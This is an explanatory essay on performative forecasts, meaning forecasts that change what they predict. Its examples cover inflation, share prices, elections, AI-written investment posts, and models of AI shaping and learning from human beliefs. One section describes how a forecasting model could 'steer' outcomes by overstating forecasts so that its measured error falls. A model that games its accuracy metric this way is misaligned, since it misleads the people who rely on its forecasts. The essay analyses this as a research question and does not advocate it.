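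Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote after a forecast of 50%, and each extra point in the forecast attracts another 0.2 points of support. A forecast of 52% then produces a result of 52.4%, but a forecast of 52.5% produces 52.5%. With an underdog effect of the same size, the forecast that comes true is about 51.7%.

A forecast that comes true even after people react to it exists whenever the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0% to 100%, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal. A curve with a jump may miss the diagonal. For example, no inflation forecast would come true if every forecast below 5% led to inflation of 6%, while any forecast of 5% or more prompted the central bank to raise interest rates and bring inflation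 down to 3%.

Finding a public forecast that stays correct after people react to it is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecasters must know how far the public will believe them, which an assistant's developer doesn't know. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in an uncertain economy a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

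Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone does what they expect others to do and fully believes a forecast, publishing it can make it come true even if it would have been wrong if kept private.

The investor George Soros thinks that markets often work this way. He says people try to understand a market while also acting to change it, and *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World* (2013) describes two feedback loops between their understanding and their actions. The website Athenarium quotes Soros as writing that markets may move away from equilibrium as easily as towards it. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2013), Soros concedes that critics who call the idea obvious are partly right,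 but complains that economists have ignored it. His account doesn't give the strength of the feedback, which determines whether a mistaken forecast fades or lasts.

### How strong feedback hides a mistake

The simplest version of the loop is:

outcome = a + b × forecast

A forecast f comes true if f = a + b × f, where a is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the forecast and b is how far the outcome moves when the forecast rises by one point. Solving for f gives f = a/(1 − b).

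The table compares two economies in which only a forecast of 2% would come true. In both, an assistant first forecasts 4%, and each later forecast equals the previous outcome.

| Round | Forecast (%), a = 1.6, b = 0.2 | Inflation (%), a = 1.6, b = 0.2 | Forecast (%), a = 0.2, b = 0.9 | Inflation (%), a = 0.2, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 3.80 | 3.62 |
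| 3 | 2.08 | 2.02 | 3.62 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.77 | 2.70 |

With weak feedback, the first forecast is wrong by 1.6 points, and everyone can see that it failed. With strong feedback, it is wrong by only 0.2 points, so the assistant looks more accurate, but it does more damage because inflation is 1.8 points higher than it would have been after a forecast of 2%.

If b is negative, a higher forecast leads to a lower outcome. With a = 3 and b = −0.5, a forecast of 4% leads to inflation of 1%. If each outcome becomes the next forecast, inflation then rises to 2.5% and settles around 2% as the swings shrink. If b is above 1 or below −1, using the last outcome as the next forecast makes each error larger than the one before.

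In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows how to calculate b from three successive forecasts. In the first economy, these are 4, 2.4 and 2.08, so b is (2.08 − 2.4)/(2.4 − 4) = 0.2. But the method assumes that nothing else changes between forecasts. If higher oil prices added half a point to inflation in the second round, the same calculation would give −0.11, and higher forecasts would seem to lower inflation.

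### How strong is the feedback from AI assistants?

For an assistant, b is the product of four factors: the share of people who get its forecast, the weight they give it, how much they change their behaviour when their expectations change, and how much that behaviour changes the outcome. Suppose that 15% of people get an inflation forecast from an assistant and move their own expectations a quarter of the way towards it. Suppose also that each extra point of expected inflation adds half a point to actual inflation. This half point combines the last two factors, so b is 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.02. A forecast that is two points too high would then raise inflation by about 0.04 points.

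With the highest exposure estimated earlier (44%, including search summaries) and the 70% weight that Americans gave the Fed's forecast in 2018, b would be about 0.15. It could reach 0.9 only if nearly everyone adopted the forecast and almost all of the change in expectations passed through to prices.

Researchers have measured some of these links much better than others.

| Link | Inflation | Shares | Elections |
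|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Rough estimates from surveys | Rough estimates from surveys | Surveys of people who use AI to learn about candidates |
| Weight on the forecast | Good estimates for central bank forecasts, none for assistants | Evidence that investors follow recommendations, less on forecasts | No good estimate for forecasts of the winner |
| Response of behaviour | Experiments on spending | Account records from one platform | Experiments on turnout |
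| Response of the outcome | No estimate for assistants | Weak evidence from ChatGPT outages | No estimate for assistants |

It is unclear whether higher inflation expectations raise or lower actual inflation. They may push up wages and prices, but in experiments in the US and the Netherlands, people who expected more inflation bought fewer expensive goods, which should hold prices down.

Feedback can be much stronger for assets, because a share is worth more today if people expect to sell it for more later. Suppose a share will pay a $5 dividend in a year and investors want a 5% return. They will pay (5 + expected price)/1.05, so b is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If they all expect a price of $100 in a year, they pay $100 now, and if they all expect $120, they pay about $119. A similar dependence on future prices lets bubbles form in simulated markets. But if only a tenth of the money in the market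 followed an assistant's forecast, b for that forecast would be nearer 0.1.

House prices may work similarly. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites research finding that price estimates from the property website Zillow directly affect what houses sell for.

### Can a forecaster gain by exaggerating?

Computer scientists call a forecast performative if it influences what it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it expects to default, which makes default more likely. When outcomes change in this way, developers usually retrain the model on new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if certain mathematical conditions hold, including a limit on the model's influence. A model is stable if no other available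 model would predict better under the conditions its own forecasts create.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 60% plus 0.3 points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 64.3%, because heads then comes up 64.3% of the time. If the forecaster says 75%, heads comes up only 67.5% of the time. Yet the average squared error falls from 0.230 to 0.225, because the higher forecast makes heads more likely and the coin therefore more predictable.

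Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A company that judged its model purely by this error would have a reason to overstate forecasts only if the model had a lot of influence. With the 0.02 estimated for inflation instead of 0.3, the stable forecast is 60.2% and the forecast with the smallest error is 60.4%, so the company would gain almost nothing by overstating.

Checking forecasts against results may not expose the problem. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people react to them, but that these forecasts may be useless. For example, a type of bank might fail half the time when forecasters put the risk at 50% and never fail when they put it at zero. Both forecasts match what happens, but depositors are better off with the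 second.

### Do election forecasts keep people at home?

The best-studied way that political forecasts can change the outcomes they predict is by affecting turnout. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether people become less likely to vote when they read that a candidate has, say, an 87% chance of winning.

The researchers first showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote, and others read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, two ways of describing the same race. Those shown the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those shown the probability expected a landslide of 64.6%.

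The researchers then had 1,171 people play an election game over five rounds. Voting cost $1, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. When a team's chance of winning was 20 percentage points from 50%, players were 3.4 points less likely to vote than in an even race. At 40 points from 50%, they were 6.9 points less likely. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect, although it varied only between 40% and 60%.

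The forecaster Nate Silver replied that the first experiment showed the opposite of what the researchers claimed, because people who saw probabilities were underconfident. Silver had a point about underconfidence, since people told that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at only 69.9% on average. But those who saw the vote share put it at 59.6%, so seeing the probability still made people more confident about who would win.

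*So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) reviews the dispute. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that probabilities make races look less close, but they found no significant effect on whether people said they would vote, even after combining four studies with 854 participants. Westwood and colleagues found no clear effect on stated intentions either. A member of Westwood's team replied that about 93% of people in their survey said they would vote whatever they read, which leaves little room to detect a change, and that saying so takes no effort. Urminsky added that people misjudge a race most when it isn't close, which is when many more of them would have to stay at home to change the result.

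Gelman remained undecided but noted that a small effect could matter. If 30% of voters follow probabilistic forecasts, 5% of those stay home as a result, and two-thirds of those who stay home are Democrats, the Democratic margin falls by about half a percentage point. In 2016, Hillary Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by 0.7.

The winner changes only if the forecast discourages one side more than the other. Suppose 52% of the electorate prefer one candidate and 48% the other, and 60% of each group would normally vote. If turnout falls by 6.9 points in both groups, the leader still wins by 52% to 48%. If it falls by that much only among the leader's supporters, the leader gets 49% and loses. Westwood and colleagues found no sign in their game that the effect differed between leading and trailing teams. They suggest that forecasts hurt Clinton because the websites publishing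 them had mostly liberal audiences.

An assistant with users in both parties would therefore be less likely to change an election's outcome this way than a forecast read mainly by one party. The assistant's wording could also matter, since "ahead by ten points" and "an 87% chance" may describe the same race.

Real elections provide stronger evidence that information about the likely result affects turnout than that probability forecasts in particular do. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. But exit polls report votes already cast, so they leave much less doubt about the result than a forecast made weeks earlier.

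### Forecasts that feed on markets

Forecasts can also influence the betting markets that other forecasters consult. On the night of the 2018 American midterms, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight misread partial results and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders may have been reacting to the same partial results, but the timing suggests that some followed the forecast.

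Chatbots' forecasts could also influence their later forecasts through betting markets. The chatbots in Wheeler's midterm test read betting odds, and if traders had already asked chatbots, those odds would partly have reflected the chatbots' earlier opinions. How many traders did so is unknown.

Such a loop would usually delay a correction without preventing it. Suppose a chatbot repeats the latest odds, and traders give its figure 30% of the weight and their own information 70%. A false jump of ten points would shrink to three points in the next round and 0.9 in the one after. The error would last much longer if traders stopped gathering their own information.

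### AI-written posts about shares

AI also influences people who never use an assistant, because they read what others have written with its help. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, studied this on two investment sites between June 2022 and December 2024. Seeking Alpha pays its authors, and editors review every article. WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, publishes posts without review. The researchers used the detection program GPTZero to estimate the probability that AI had written each text. GPTZero was right 98% of the time in their own test.

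| | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability that AI wrote a text | Peak of 13.7% in late 2023 | 7.1% at the end of 2024 |
| When AI use was higher | When authors covered a company for the first time in six months | After heavy buying by individual investors |
| Disagreement in comments after an AI text | 10% lower | No significant change |
| Ability of individuals' trades to predict returns | Better | No better |
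| Extreme, lottery-like price rises soon afterwards | Less common | Odds 44% higher |

Shares rose by about 0.35% in the week after a very positive AI-written article appeared on Seeking Alpha, and did not fall back. That suggests the articles contained useful information, so readers who agreed more after reading them were probably better informed. On WallStreetBets, the tone of an AI-written post predicted the tone of the comments below it, and trading volume and volatility rose over the five days after the post.

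The WallStreetBets results don't show that AI caused the turbulence. WallStreetBets users turned to AI after a surge of buying, which could have made prices volatile anyway. Some findings also changed between drafts. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the draft from five months earlier, found that AI texts did not predict future returns on either site and that comments became more uniform on both. The contrast between a calmer Seeking Alpha and a more volatile WallStreetBets is the safer finding because it appears in both versions.

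### When AI learns from beliefs it has shaped

Text that people write with an assistant's help can become training data for the next model. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to a population's beliefs when this loop runs for a long time.

Each person starts with one piece of information, which is right on average. In every round they average the beliefs of the people they listen to, and then mix in the AI's answer:

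new belief = (1 − β) × average of the people they listen to + β × AI's answer

new AI answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

Here β is how much a person relies on the AI, and ρ is how slowly the AI updates. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, with or without the AI. The researchers measure how far that shared belief is from the plain average of everyone's starting information, the best estimate available.

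Suppose Ann expects inflation of 5% and Ben expects 2%, so the best estimate is 3.5%. Ann gives her own view a weight of 80% and Ben's 20%. Ben gives his own 60% and Ann's 40%. Without an AI they settle on 4%, because Ann has more influence. The table adds an AI that each of them gives a weight of 20%. The slow version of the AI keeps 90% of its old answer in each round, and the fast version keeps 10%.

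| AI's training data | Updating | Final belief (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Ann and Ben equally | Slow | 3.65 | 0.15 |
| Ann and Ben equally | Fast | 3.86 | 0.36 |
| 90% Ann, 10% Ben | Slow | 4.49 | 0.99 |
| 90% Ann, 10% Ben | Fast | 4.19 | 0.69 |

With balanced data, the slow-updating AI keeps a fair average from before Ann influenced Ben, while the fast-updating one continues to learn from beliefs that already give Ann too much weight. Slow updating gives no protection when the data is unbalanced, because both AIs then make the error worse.

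Because a real developer would not know who listens to whom, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues ask whether any choice of training weights would improve accuracy across a broad range of social networks and patterns of AI use. They find a range of such weights if the AI updates slowly enough, but none, apart from possible isolated exceptions, if it updates too fast. Separate AI systems that learn from particular communities or topics improve accuracy in every case the paper considers, and replacing them with one global system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

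People in the model end up agreeing even without AI, so this is a theory of common error rather than homogenization. It also leaves out information that arrives after the start. Real households see new prices every week, and statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month, which should pull a mistaken consensus back towards the truth. Similarly, Hardt cites studies in which fresh or accumulated human data stabilized language models trained partly on their own output. The theory seems more relevant to questions that take a long time to resolve, such as what inflation will be in ten years.

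### Could people stop producing the knowledge that AI relies on?

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider a slower danger, in which good advice discourages people from learning. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for instance, has to understand how bonds work and also how much risk they can afford. The argument then goes as follows:

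1. When people study a decision, they learn about their own situation and also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.
2. They ignore this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make.
3. An AI that gives accurate personal advice makes their effort less worthwhile, so they study less.
4. The stock of general knowledge shrinks, which makes studying less rewarding still.

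If effort responds strongly enough to its rewards, the economy can have two stable outcomes, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. More accurate personal advice makes the second outcome easier to reach, and beyond some level of accuracy it is the only one. The advice makes people better off at every moment but can leave them worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn have the opposite effect and always help.

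Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar conclude that personal advice from AI should be made deliberately less precise. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, this could mean a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. That is a drastic remedy to base on a model whose thresholds nobody has estimated. The paper does cite evidence for part of the mechanism, but this evidence measures activity on websites rather than how much people know. Activity on the programming site Stack Overflow fell as people took their questions to AI, and people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT handles well.

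Other scholars disagree about how far to rely on the result. Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, finds the argument close to concerns he had already raised. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has only one generation at a time, made up of identical people who all choose the same effort. In reality, some people enjoy learning for its own sake, and grandparents pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including these people would change the paper's main results about stability.

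AI could also produce new knowledge itself. In an extension of the model, data that AI generates without human effort keeps general knowledge from vanishing completely. But the economy can still get stuck at a low level if that data is an imperfect substitute for human learning.

The threat seems limited for inflation, because statistical agencies pay people to collect prices and would keep doing so even if every household stopped studying the economy. Research on small companies is more exposed. If investors take an assistant's advice instead of reading accounts and posting what they find, later assistants will have less to learn from, and fewer people will be able to notice when the advice is wrong.
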